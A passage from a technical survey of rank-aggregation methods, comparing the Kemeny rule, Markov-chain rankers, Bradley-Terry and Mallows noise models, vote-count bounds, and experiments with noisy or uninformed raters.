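| C, A, B | 0 | 1 |

The three tie under the Kemeny rule, so it may put C at either end. Copeland's rule puts C in the middle if a tied pair counts as half a win for each side, which is the safest place for a candidate that nobody has judged. The experiment is good evidence for Copeland's rule when ballots are sparse, but weak evidence for preferring it when they are complete. De Weerdt and colleagues do not report how many simulated profiles each average covers.

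They found that local Kemenization, which swaps neighbours when a majority supports the change, improved most of the methods considerably. To explain this, they state a theorem that such a swap always reduces the expected number of mistakes under the Mallows model. Condorcet's 60 voters are a counterexample. Local Kemenization changes their Borda ranking from B, A, C to A, B, C, but at p = 0.6 the probability that B is above A is 84 per cent. This is because the large majority for B over C and the smaller one for C over A together outweigh A's six-vote margin over B. The swap raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.99 to 1.66, even though it lowers the total disagreement. The Kemeny ranking B, C, A has 0.34 expected mistakes at the same p, and for these voters it has the fewest of any ranking whatever p is.

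### Strengths instead of positions

In the Mallows model the truth is only an order. It has no way to express that the first candidate is far better than the second while the second and third are almost equal. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each candidate X a positive strength w(X), and X wins a comparison with Y with probability

w(X) / (w(X) + w(Y))

A candidate with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four.

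MC3 recovers these strengths exactly when the proportions of votes equal the true probabilities. At X, the chain draws Y with probability 1/m and moves there if a randomly drawn ballot has Y above X, so it moves from X to Y with probability w(Y)/(m(w(X) + w(Y))). Suppose the walk's share of time on each candidate is proportional to its strength. Then the flow from X to Y is proportional to

w(X) × w(Y) / (m(w(X) + w(Y)))

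This expression is symmetric in X and Y, so the flow from Y back to X is the same, a condition called *detailed balance*. If it holds for every pair, each candidate gains as much as it loses, and the shares are stationary. Every candidate can win against every other, so the walk can reach all of them and the stationary distribution is unique.

For example, if A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, then 60 voters whose votes match the probabilities exactly would prefer A to B by 36 to 24, B to C by 40 to 20 and A to C by 45 to 15. MC3's shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which are in the same ratios as the strengths. The Borda scores of 81, 64 and 35 give the right order but not the right ratios.

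No set of Bradley-Terry strengths fits Condorcet's 60 voters exactly, because the model does not allow cycles. In the model, the odds around any loop multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 33/27 × 42/18 × 35/25, or about 4. The maximum likelihood strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.315 for A, 0.403 for B and 0.282 for C. MC3's shares are close to these, at 0.324, 0.399 and 0.277, and both methods put A above C. Under the Mallows model with p at 0.6, C is above A with probability 82 per cent, so for the same votes, the choice of noise model decides whether A or C should finish second.

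### Rank Centrality

When every pair has been compared, MC3 is nearly the same as the chain that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) designed for Bradley-Terry data in *Rank Centrality*. The two differ only in how often the walk stays where it is, which does not affect the shares. When some comparisons are missing, they also weight moves differently. The pairwise version of MC3 that Negahban and colleagues tested picks at random from the current candidate's own opponents, while Rank Centrality divides every candidate's move probabilities by the largest number of opponents any candidate has.

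In MC3's version, detailed balance holds when each item's share is proportional to its strength times its number of opponents. This explains why MC3 put B first in the earlier example, where A beat B and B beat C, each by 6 to 4, and nobody compared A with C. The strengths of A, B and C that fit these results are in the ratio 9:6:4. B has two opponents and the others have one each, so MC3's shares are in the ratio 9:12:4. Rank Centrality gives 9:6:4, as fair bets did.

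Negahban and colleagues bound how far the shares π can be from the true strengths w, scaled to add up to 1, when each chosen pair is compared k times:

‖π − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ C × b^(5/2) × (κ/ξ) × √(log m / (kD))

The left side is the relative error, measured by Euclidean distance. On the right, D is the largest number of opponents any candidate has, κ is D divided by the smallest number any candidate has, and b is the strongest candidate's strength divided by the weakest's. The *spectral gap* ξ measures how quickly a random walk along the compared pairs spreads over all the candidates, and it is small if only a few compared pairs connect two otherwise separate groups. C is a constant of at least 8, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4/m^(C/8) if k is large enough.

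The error therefore halves when the number of comparisons per pair quadruples. For randomly chosen pairs, slightly more than m log m comparisons in total are enough as m grows. This is close to the minimum, because with fewer comparisons, some candidates are likely to have no connection to the rest. The constants are too large for planning a real survey. For 100 candidates with strengths up to ten times apart, the condition on k requires about 1.2 million comparisons of every pair.

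In simulations with 400 candidates and a tenfold range of strengths, Rank Centrality's error was about the same as that of maximum likelihood and kept shrinking as k grew. The errors of Borda's rule and the pairwise versions of MC1 to MC4 levelled off above zero, because more votes on the same pairs do not correct for uneven sets of opponents.

Rank Centrality is unreliable for candidates with few comparisons. On results from the 2002 NASCAR season, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among 83 drivers, although each had driven in only one of the 36 races. Negahban and colleagues address this by adding a small number of imaginary wins to both sides of every comparison.

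### How many votes are enough

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, proved that no rule needs fewer Mallows votes than the Kemeny rule, with ties broken at random, to find the true ranking with a given probability. They also showed that at most a constant factor more votes is enough for any rule that returns the pairwise majority ranking whenever one exists, such as the Slater rule, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs.

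All of these rules succeed if every pairwise majority is correct. Under the Mallows model, the average voter contributes at least 2p − 1 to the margin in favour of the truth on each pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, the chance that n voters tie or get a particular pair wrong is at most exp(−n(2p − 1)²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance of any wrong majority is at most ε if

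n ≥ 2/(2p − 1)² × ln(m²/(2ε))

(The constant printed in the paper is a quarter of this. Each voter's contribution to a margin ranges from −1 to 1, and the printed version uses Hoeffding's inequality as if the range had length 1.)

| Candidates | p | Votes that guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 346 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 576 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1,382 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only 230 votes, while halving the voters' edge over chance quadruples the number of votes. These totals are sufficient, but fewer votes may be enough. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower limit for every possible rule, which is 13 votes for ten candidates at p = 0.6. The two limits grow at the same rate with the number of candidates, but they are far apart in any particular case.

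Plurality does far worse because it counts only first places, which weak candidates rarely get. At p = 0.6, the worst of 20 candidates comes first on about one ballot in 6,650. The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Borda's rule needs at most on the order of m² ln(m/ε) votes, and possibly fewer.

Once every majority is correct, MC4 with its dead ends repaired ranks the candidates in their true order, because the best remaining candidate is always the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny rule returns the same ranking, so the 346 votes are enough for both methods. With that much data, a Kemeny ranking is also easy to compute by sorting the candidates by pairwise majority. The two methods can differ only when some majority is wrong or tied. In that case, the Kemeny rule can sometimes correct the error by weighing the margins, which MC4 ignores.

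### What the noise models take for granted

The Mallows model makes all neighbouring pairs equally hard to order. A rater is as likely to confuse the two largest countries as any other two neighbours in the list, whatever the gaps in population. The Bradley-Terry model lets difficulty vary, but the odds for neighbouring pairs must multiply to give the odds for pairs further apart. If a rater orders each neighbouring pair among ten candidates correctly 60 per cent of the time, they put the first above the last 97.5 per cent of the time under Bradley-Terry and 93.6 per cent under Mallows.

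However, the methods can find the right order under weaker assumptions than either model makes. Given enough independent votes, the Kemeny rule and MC4 need only a majority for the better candidate in every pair. MC3 succeeds if the better candidate also has at least as much support as the worse one against every third candidate, which is true in both models. Without this condition, MC3 can get the order wrong no matter how many votes there are. Suppose Peter is better than Paul and the proportions in the 81-voter example are the true long-run probabilities. With enough votes, the Kemeny rule and MC4 will put Peter first, but MC3 will keep putting Paul first. Interpreting MC3's shares as strengths requires the whole Bradley-Terry model.

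Both models also treat all raters as equally skilled. If skill varies under the Mallows model, the most likely true ranking minimises a weighted total, with the same weights as in the central bank example. The plain Kemeny rule counts all raters equally, so it then gives the more skilled ones too little influence. Pooling votes for MC3 has the same drawback.

Whether voters judge independently mainly affects how much to trust the result. If Condorcet's 60 voters were 20 groups of three who copied each other, there would be only 20 independent judgements. The Kemeny ranking would stay the same, but at p = 0.6 that ranking would be only 1.7 times as likely as A, B, C, rather than 5.1 times. Uneven copying can also change the ranking itself. If the 17 voters with the ballot B, C, A copied one person and should count as one, the majority preferences give the order A, B, C, which becomes the Kemeny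 ranking.

More votes do not remove an error that raters share. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models' comparisons of pairs of answers to train other models, and found cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of the sets of four answers. They treat the cycles as random errors and remove them with a fast approximation to the Kemeny rule, citing that rule's maximum likelihood property under the Mallows model. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, so removing cycles does not correct this kind of bias.

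Even if voters' errors aren't independent, the Kemeny ranking can't be far from the truth when the ballots are close to it on average. In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) assume only that the ballots' average distance from the truth is at most t. The Kemeny ranking is on average at least as close to the ballots as the truth is, so its average distance from them is also at most t. The distance between the Kemeny ranking and the truth is no more than the sum of their distances from any ballot, so averaging over the ballots shows that the two are at most 2t apart. No rule can guarantee a smaller bound in general. If Condorcet's 60 voters got at most 1.4 of the three pairs wrong on average, the truth differs from the Kemeny ranking B, C, A on at most two pairs, so A, B, C is still possible.

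## Experiments with noisy raters and a known right answer

A noise model predicts how well each rule should do if raters err the way the model assumes. Some experimenters test those predictions with simulated raters, whose errors they control. Others ask people to rank things whose correct order is known, and accept whatever errors people make.

### Simulated voters

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, did both. In their simulations, ten voters ranked four candidates. Some voters followed the Mallows model, with p between 0.55 and 0.67. Others followed the *Thurstone model*, in which each voter perceives every candidate's true strength with a normally distributed error and ranks the candidates accordingly. They generated 100,000 profiles at each noise level and applied five rules: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, a rule that fits the Thurstone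 model to the votes, and *maximin*, which ranks candidates by the votes they get in their worst pairwise contest. They counted how often each rule put the wrong candidate first and how many of the six pairs it got wrong.

Borda's rule was best or close to best in almost every setting, except on votes from the Mallows model with p above 0.6, where the Kemeny rule did slightly better. Even on votes from the Thurstone model, Borda's rule did almost exactly as well as the rule designed for that model. Plurality was the worst at finding the best candidate, and both plurality and maximin gave poor full rankings. The Kemeny rule can do worse than other rules when votes are very noisy because the most likely ranking need not have the fewest expected mistakes.

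Ties matter a lot with so few voters. At p = 0.6, ten voters split 5 to 5 on a given pair of neighbours in the true order about a fifth of the time, so there is often more than one Kemeny ranking. An earlier version of the study broke these ties incorrectly, and the 2013 paper corrects the error.

With 50 voters, the Kemeny rule finds the exact true ranking much more often. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 Mallows profiles with 50 voters and eight candidates at each of two noise levels, expressed as φ = (1 − p)/p.

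| φ | p | Profiles where the truth is a Kemeny ranking | Average share of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 822 of 1,000 | 0.5% |

(The figures in the second row don't quite fit together. In each of the other 178 profiles, at least one of the 28 pairs must be wrong, which puts the average at 0.64 per cent or more. The 822 is about what one would expect, since each of the seven neighbouring pairs has roughly a 2.6 per cent chance of a wrong majority.)

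The bound from Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 95 per cent success with 45 votes at the first noise level and 207 at the second. Fifty votes are therefore enough at the first level. At the second, fifty votes are about a quarter of the number needed for the guarantee, but the true ranking is still among the Kemeny rankings 82 per cent of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues mainly wanted to rank AI programs from noisy scores that arrive two at a time. In a simulation with φ at 0.3, the share of wrong pairs, averaged over the first 10,000 rounds, was 0.6 per cent for Elo, the chess rating system based on the Bradley-Terry model. It was 1.0 per cent for both a Kemeny-based method and Copeland's rule, and 1.2 per cent for ranked pairs. These small differences are in how fast the methods learn. The researchers also ranked eight players, most of them AI programs, on 57 Atari games. They took the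 Kemeny ranking of the 57 results as the correct answer, so this part of the study can't show whether the Kemeny rule is accurate.

### Puzzles and dots

In the second half of their study, Mao and colleagues paid online workers ten cents per ranking. In one task, workers ranked four sliding puzzles, each with eight numbered tiles to put in order on a three-by-three board, by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. The shortest solution took 5, 7, 9 or 11 moves, and each of the others took three more than the one before. Puzzles with longer solutions were harder to compare. In the other task, workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The first had 200, and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before.

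Each task had 40 sets of items at each of the four difficulty levels, and about 20 workers ranked each set, which makes 3,200 rankings per task. Mao and colleagues then applied the same five rules to random samples of ten workers.

Borda's rule, the favourite in the simulations, was now consistently among the worst at picking the top item, and at several difficulty levels its disadvantage was significant at 1 per cent. Plurality was never the worst at this task. In full rankings, plurality and maximin again made clearly more mistakes than the other rules, and none of Borda, Kemeny and the Thurstone rule was consistently ahead. The average number of wrong pairs was between 0.6 and 1.8 out of six, depending on difficulty.

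So plurality did well only at choosing a single item. Mao and colleagues support using it for that purpose, partly because each worker gives one vote instead of a ranking. For a full ranking, they recommend Borda's rule as simple and accurate.

The researchers expected the puzzle results to depart from the models because the workers put in very different amounts of effort. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, built a physical copy or wrote a program to find the shortest solution. The results for the dot pictures were more surprising, since workers had little choice but to judge them by eye.

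One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that people take more care over first place than over the rest. Suppose a rater puts the best of four items first with probability 0.4 and each of the others first with probability 0.2, then orders the remaining three at random. The order of these three contains no information, but Borda's rule still counts it. Borda then needs about 1.5 times as many raters as plurality to separate the best item from another one equally reliably. Under the Mallows model at p = 0.6, plurality instead needs about 1.2 times as many raters as Borda to separate the top two.

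The size of these effects is uncertain. Each level had only 40 sets of items, and the samples of ten were drawn from the same 20 workers and overlap heavily, so the significance tests may overstate how reliable the differences are.

### Errors of different shapes

Two groups of raters can be right equally often and still call for different rules. Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2017), in *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics*, simulated groups of 5 to 100 judges who ranked four items. Every judge had a 10 per cent chance of submitting the true ranking. What varied was how the other 90 per cent was distributed over the 23 wrong rankings. Volzhanin and colleagues counted how often each rule returned exactly the true ranking. They compared Borda's rule, the Kemeny rule, the ranking with the smallest footrule distance, and the most common ballot. (They also list Kemeny's original distance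 as a separate method, but without ties it picks the same rankings.)

| Errors | Chance of each wrong ranking | Best rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap of neighbours at most | 30% for three rankings, 0 for the rest | Borda | Most common ballot |
| Rarer with distance | From 9.5% for one swap to 1.6% for a full reversal | Borda, Kemeny and footrule about equal | Most common ballot |
| All equally likely | 3.9% | Most common ballot | Borda |

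In the first case, three wrong rankings are each three times as common as the true one, so the most common ballot is almost never the true ranking. The other rules still recover the true ranking because 70 per cent of judges order each neighbouring pair correctly. Borda's rule needs the fewest judges. When the true order is A, B, C, D, a judge who swaps B and C puts A two places above B instead of one, and Borda's rule counts the extra place as evidence for A over B. The Kemeny rule uses only the fact that A is above B, so it needs about 1.8 times as many judges to rank A above B as reliably.

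In the second case, the true ranking gets 10 per cent of the ballots and each of its three nearest neighbours gets 9.5 per cent. Picking the most common ballot is then close to choosing at random among the four rankings, and adding judges hardly helps.

The third case is roughly what happens if a few judges know the answer and the rest guess. The true ranking is more than twice as common as any other, so choosing the most common ballot soon gives the right answer as judges are added. But the guesses split almost evenly on each pair, and only 53 per cent of judges order any given pair correctly. Even with 100 judges, the majority on a pair is right only about 70 per cent of the time. Borda, Kemeny and footrule each returned the true ranking in fewer than half of the runs.

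Volzhanin and colleagues conclude that methods that need heavy computation bring little benefit. That is fair for four items, but so few items leave little room for a more elaborate method to show an advantage. They deliberately kept the judges' accuracy low, because at 20 per cent or more every rule quickly approached perfection.

### Facts from memory

Real questions produce a mixture of these patterns. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information* (2009), Steyvers, Lee and colleagues gave 78 students at the University of California, Irvine, 17 general-knowledge questions. Each question asked them to put ten items in order, such as US presidents by date, rivers by length or the Ten Commandments. The researchers scored each answer by its Kendall tau distance from the correct order, which is at most 45 and averages 22.5 for a random guess.

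Steyvers and colleagues compared Borda's rule and the most common ballot with two statistical models, one based on the Thurstone model and the other on the Mallows model. Both statistical models allowed for some students who were purely guessing.

| Ranking | Average wrong pairs | Share of students it equalled or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone model | 7.29 | 84.8% |
| Mallows model | 7.29 | 85.1% |
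| Borda | 7.47 | 85.3% |
| Best single student | 7.8 | |
| Most common ballot | 9.67 | 68.2% |
| Average student | 13.3 | |

The Mallows version is the nearest thing here to a test of the Kemeny rule. It estimates the most likely true order while setting aside the apparent guessers, so its answer is roughly the Kemeny ranking of everyone else. It did better than Borda's rule on seven questions, worse on seven and equally well on three. Some of the gaps were large. On the Ten Commandments, for which the Thurstone version classed 32 per cent of students as guessing, the Mallows model got seven pairs wrong and Borda's rule got 12 wrong. On football teams' Super Bowl appearances, the Mallows model got 15 wrong, against ten for Borda's rule. Averaged over all the questions, the difference is less than a fifth of a pair, too small to favour either method.

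The most common ballot was exactly right on two questions, holidays and presidents, where four or five students knew the whole order. No other method got any question exactly right. But on eight of the 17 questions no two students gave the same order, so the "most common" ballot was one drawn at random. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, so a method that worked for Volzhanin and colleagues with 24 possible orders can easily fail here.

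Apart from setting aside the guessers, none of these methods uses a student's answers to estimate how much that student knows. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, did this with a Thurstone model in which each rater has their own precision, and more precise raters have more influence on the result. The model estimates precision without the answer key, from how closely a rater's ranking fits the order inferred from all the rankings. When 26 students ranked 44 US presidents, the correlation between their estimated imprecision and their actual errors was 0.95. The lowest correlation for any general-knowledge question was 0.47, for the hardness of materials.

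Lee and colleagues tested the model against Borda's rule on 23 data sets. Both methods usually beat 80 to 90 per cent of the participants. The model usually outperformed Borda's rule, and it won all four contests in which people predicted a ranking: the National Football League, the two conferences of the National Basketball Association, and a season of the reality show *Survivor*. They still call the evidence for its superiority "far from definitive". Much of that evidence comes from the same 78 students and 17 questions as the earlier study. They expect that a version of Borda's rule with weights for expertise would do about as well, which suggests that the weights account for most of the advantage.

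### Graders who see only a few papers

The people in these studies ranked every item. In an online course where a thousand students grade one another, each student can read only a handful of papers. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014) simulated such a course in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*. Each student ranked a random bundle of k papers, and k students ranked each paper. A student's ability determined both the true position of their own paper and their accuracy as a grader. In the noisiest setting, the chance of judging a pair correctly ranged from 0.5 for the weakest students to 1 for the strongest.

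The table shows the percentage of all pairs of papers that Borda's rule and MC4 put in the right order.

| Graders' accuracy | Borda, k = 5 | MC4, k = 5 | Borda, k = 8 | MC4, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 92.6 | 88.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Perfect | 90.4 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 |

MC4 beat Borda's rule only when the graders made no mistakes. Caragiannis and colleagues conclude that MC4 is a good choice only in that case, although with bundles of five and slightly noisy graders it was less than a percentage point behind Borda. A third method was much more sensitive to grading errors. It goes through the ballots in random order, copies every preference that doesn't contradict an earlier one, and fills the gaps at random. With bundles of eight, it recovered 97.2 per cent of pairs from perfect graders and 74.0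 per cent from the noisiest.

MC4's trouble with noise probably comes from its majority threshold. A student who grades eight papers compares 28 pairs, so a thousand students make 28,000 comparisons. The course has 499,500 pairs of papers, or about 18 for every comparison. Nearly all the pairs that get compared are compared by only one student, and MC4 treats that student's opinion as a majority, with the same weight as a unanimous verdict from the whole class.

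Suppose a careless grader puts a weak paper above an excellent one. The walk spends a lot of its time on the excellent paper, and the mistake lets it move from there to the weak one, so the weak paper gains a large, undeserved share of the walk's time. Under Borda's rule, the same mistake affects one of the 56 comparisons that make up a paper's score and changes that score by one point.

With perfect graders, this sensitivity is an advantage. One comparison is then enough to establish which paper is better, and the only problem left is the luck of the draw, since a good paper scores badly under Borda's rule if it lands in strong bundles. MC4 takes the strength of a paper's opponents into account and can correct for this. (The description of the chain doesn't mention any repair for dead ends, which could matter too.)

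Caragiannis and colleagues also tried giving more weight to rankings from students who did well themselves. This brought no significant improvement, which they attributed to the small bundles.

The way the course distributed papers affected accuracy more than many changes of rule did. If the same eight graders all rank the same eight papers, no comparison connects one group of papers with another. Borda's rule then recovered the correct order of only 84.3 per cent of pairs, even with perfect graders, ten percentage points fewer than with random bundles. The whole order is certain only if every two papers appear together in some bundle, which for a thousand papers requires each student to rank at least 33.

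### Choosing a rule by splitting the raters

Since the best rule depends on the noise, a user would like to work out from the ballots which rule to use. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes a way to do this without assuming any noise model:

1. Divide the raters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each rule under consideration to both groups, and measure the Kendall tau distance between its two rankings, counting half a disagreement for any pair that either ranking ties.
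3. Repeat this with new random divisions, and choose the rule with the smallest average distance.

The idea is that a good rule should give nearly the same answer if someone collected the ballots again. The user has to exclude rules that favour particular candidates, because a rule that always ranked candidates alphabetically would give exactly the same answer every time.

The researchers tested the method on simulated profiles in which 100 raters each ranked ten of 100 items. With Mallows ballots, the Kemeny rule produced the closest rankings from the two halves of the ballots, and its ranking from all the ballots was closest to the truth. With ballots from the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, the maximum likelihood rule for that model did best on both measures. In general, rules that agreed better across the halves were closer to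 the truth.

The method should also detect the kind of noise that would explain why plurality did well in the puzzle and dot experiments. If the first place on each ballot is informative and the lower places are thoroughly shuffled, the method provably picks plurality from any finite set of positional scoring rules that includes plurality, given enough ballots. The results of a rule that uses the lower places would reflect a pattern in one half of the ballots and often the opposite pattern in the other.

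The Kemeny rule did less well on real data. The researchers applied the method to two rounds of 1,635 and 1,729 proposals for the ALMA radio telescope, in which every applicant ranked ten of the others' proposals. Borda's rule, the Plackett-Luce rule and a specially optimised scoring rule had similar distances between the halves, and the Kemeny rule did notably worse.

This has several possible causes, which the experiment can't separate. There were too many proposals to find a Kemeny ranking, so the program used the best ranking it found in 15 minutes per half-split comparison. The errors of real reviewers may not resemble the Mallows model. The comparisons were also far sparser than in the simulations, with about one for every 18 pairs of proposals instead of nine for every ten. Sparse ballots also hurt the Kemeny rule in the simulations by de Weerdt and colleagues.

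The choice of rule varied more in city elections. In 21 of 25 elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking from both halves in every split, but it was not always the same rule.

The two halves can agree and still be wrong, because an error that most raters share turns up in both. Splitting also halves the number of raters, and the rule that does best with 50 may not do best with 100. In the simulations by Mao and colleagues, more noise favoured Borda over Kemeny. Fewer raters might have the same effect, so the method could slightly favour Borda when the two rules are close.

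### Kemeny and MC4 on the same raters

Very few studies test both the Kemeny rule and MC4 on the same raters against a known answer. Mao and colleagues and Volzhanin and colleagues tested the Kemeny rule but no Markov chain. Caragiannis and colleagues tested MC4 without the Kemeny rule, and Lee and colleagues tested neither.

Comparisons of many methods often don't score them against a known right answer. Ali and Meila judged their 104 algorithms by total disagreement with the ballots, and the search-engine test by Dwork and colleagues measured distance from the engines' own lists. *Quantifying Human Bias and Knowledge to guide ML models during Training* (2022) applies both a Kemeny rule and a Markov-chain aggregator to people's rankings of the features in a data set, but how much weight a feature deserves is largely a matter of judgement. Geneticists have also compared aggregation methods,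 as in *Systematic comparison of ranking aggregation methods for gene lists in experimental results* (Wang, Law and colleagues, 2022), but nobody knows the complete true order of the genes in a real experiment, so the full right answer has to come from simulation.

A small experiment would rarely show a difference between the Kemeny rule and MC4. If no pair ties and the programmer has repaired MC4's dead ends (states the chain can't leave), the two methods return the same ranking whenever the majorities form no cycle. With three Mallows voters, three candidates and p = 0.6, only 4.5 per cent of profiles contain a cycle. Every margin in such a cycle is one vote, so the Kemeny rule can't break it any better than MC4 can.

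The difference should be much larger on data like the peer grades and the telescope reviews, where most majorities consist of one person and cycles are easy to find. An exact Kemeny ranking is also hardest to compute on such data. A fair test would need perhaps 50 to 100 items, enough for the methods to produce different rankings but few enough for a solver to finish, with each rater seeing only some of them.

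## Raters who do not know the subject

In most of the experiments so far, more raters put a typical pair in the right order than in the wrong one. A survey of the general public may include many people who know nothing about some of the items, and their effect depends on how they fill in the ballot. Their errors tend to cancel out if they guess, but add up if they share a misconception. They can also leave out the items they don't know.

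To see the difference for a single pair of items, suppose 20 informed raters each have an 80 per cent chance of ordering the two correctly, and 80 others know less. The table gives the chance that the majority is right, counting a tie as a coin toss.

| What the 80 others do | Expected votes for the right order | Majority right | Majority right with ten times as many of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 16 of 20 | 99.8% | almost certain |
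| Guess | 56 of 100 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Get it right 40% of the time | 48 of 100 | 34% | 9% |

Raters who guess make the result less reliable, but adding enough raters in the same proportions will make up for it. If the uninformed raters are misled instead, and do even moderately worse than guessing, a bigger survey makes the wrong answer more certain. In a survey of 100, the 20 informed raters supply 16 correct votes on average, so 34 of the other 80 must also be correct to reach half. The expected majority is therefore wrong once the others are right less than 42.5 per cent of the time.

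### What this does to Kemeny, MC3 and MC4

With only two candidates, all three methods follow the majority, so the table applies to each of them. With more candidates they react differently.

Under the Kemeny rule, a guesser adds the same expected disagreement to every possible ranking, so guessing affects the result only through chance. It can still reverse some majorities. If all 45 pairs among ten candidates were like the one above, about five majorities would be wrong. Most of these would be narrow. The Kemeny rule can correct some of them because it weighs majorities by their margins, while MC4 treats narrow and wide majorities alike. A shared misconception can produce a wide majority, which is harder to correct under the Kemeny rule because the rule gives wide majorities more weight.

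Guessers affect MC3 differently from the other two methods, by acting like random jumps in the walk. A guesser ranks Y above X half the time, so when the walk draws a guesser's ballot, it moves to any given candidate with probability 1/(2m), regardless of the candidates. On average, if a fraction g of the raters guess, MC3 gives the same shares as it would if they were removed and the walk jumped to a random candidate with probability g/(2 − g) at each step. If 80 of 100 raters guess, that probability is two-thirds. Many guessers therefore bring MC3 close to Borda's rule, as frequent jumps do.

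Guessing can even help. In the earlier profile where 59 raters submit A, B, C and one submits C, A, B, MC3 ranks C above B because B has no votes against A. If two guessers join and happen to submit opposite ballots, every candidate gains one vote against every other. The products that determine MC3's ranking become 60 for B and 4 for C, so B moves above C.

### One unfamiliar candidate

Raters are often unfamiliar with particular items rather than the whole subject. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and 20 of 100 raters are informed. Of those 20, 16 submit A, B, C and four submit B, C, A. The other 80 know that B is above C but have never heard of A.

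| What the 80 do with A | A against B | A against C | Kemeny | MC4 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 16 to 4 | 16 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Put it in a random place | 43 to 57 | 69 to 31 | B, A, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Put it last | 16 to 84 | 16 to 84 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, A, C |

(The second row uses average votes, and MC4 includes the repair for dead ends.)

A rater who knows that B ranks above C but knows nothing about A might insert A at random. Only one of the three possible places is above B, so such raters rank A above B a third of the time and above C two-thirds of the time, which puts A in the middle. Their guesses would cancel out only if they guessed the whole order, including the part they know.

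If the 80 leave A out, the Kemeny rule and MC4 rely on the 20 people who know about A and recover the true order. This requires the program to treat a blank as "no comparison". If it instead ranks missing candidates last, the first row becomes the third, and the 80 people who expressed no opinion about A count as voting against it.

MC3 returns the same ranking in all three rows, but for different reasons. When the 80 raters leave A out, MC3 gives B a share of 0.68, A 0.29 and C 0.04. B comes first because far more raters considered B than considered A, as in the earlier example of partial lists. When the 80 put A last, MC3 still ranks A above C, but only because nobody ranks C above B.

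### Weighting raters whose skill is known

If we know how often each rater is right, we can correct for both guessing and misconceptions. Suppose a rater who orders pairs correctly with probability p ranks X above Y. That vote has probability p if X really is better and 1 − p if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds in favour of X by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best weight for each vote is therefore

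w = log(p/(1 − p))

This is the weight from the central bank example, and under the Mallows model it works for whole rankings too: the most likely truth is the ranking with the smallest weighted total distance from the ballots. Meir, Amir and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, prove a version of this for voters who judge each pair independently. (Their one-line definition of the Kemeny rule uses only the winner of each pair, which would make it the Slater rule. The result needs the usual definition, with margins.)

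A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, a guesser gets 0, and a rater who is right 40 per cent of the time gets −0.41. A negative weight has the same effect as reversing the ballot and giving it a positive weight of the same size, because a ranking's distance from a ballot and its distance from the reversed ballot add up to the total number of pairs.

So misled raters are useful if we know they are misled. With these weights, the 100 raters in the third row of the first table get the pair right about 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the informed raters alone. MC3 could draw ballots in proportion to their weights, and MC4 could use weighted majorities, though the theorem covers only the Kemeny rule.

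But a single weight per rater assumes that the rater is equally reliable about everything. The 80 raters who put A last are right about one pair in three, so each has a weight of −0.69. The informed raters are right about 87 per cent of pairs, so each has a weight of 1.87. The negative weight reverses the 80 ballots, which then count as A, C, B with a total weight of 55, against 37 for the informed raters. The weighted Kemeny ranking is therefore A, C, B. It puts A in the right place but ranks C above B, although all 100 raters ranked B above C.

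### Estimating skill from agreement

Usually nobody knows p. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023) say in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* that asking raters how accurate they are often works poorly. They instead estimate each rater's skill from the average distance between that rater's ballot and everyone else's. This works because good raters' ballots are all close to the truth, and so to one another, while bad raters tend to be wrong in different ways. They call this the "Anna Karenina principle", after the novel's opening line about happy and unhappy families.

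For independent judgements, the relation is easy to derive. Let f be the probability that a rater gets a pair wrong. Two raters disagree on a pair when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂. Averaging over all the other raters, whose mean error is μ, a rater's expected distance from the rest is

π = μ + (1 − 2μ)f

Worse raters are further from the others when μ is below one half and closer to them when μ is above one half.

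| The 80 others | Mean error μ | Distance of an informed rater | Distance of one of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.44 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| Right 40% of the time | 0.52 | 0.512 | 0.496 |

Informed raters stand out slightly when the crowd includes guessers, but when it includes misled raters, the informed ones can look like the worst, and weighting by agreement then reduces their influence. No method that uses only the distances between ballots can fix this, because those distances would stay the same if every rater reversed their ballot. They therefore can't distinguish a crowd with a mean error of 0.52 from one with a mean error of 0.48. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a few pairs whose correct order is known.

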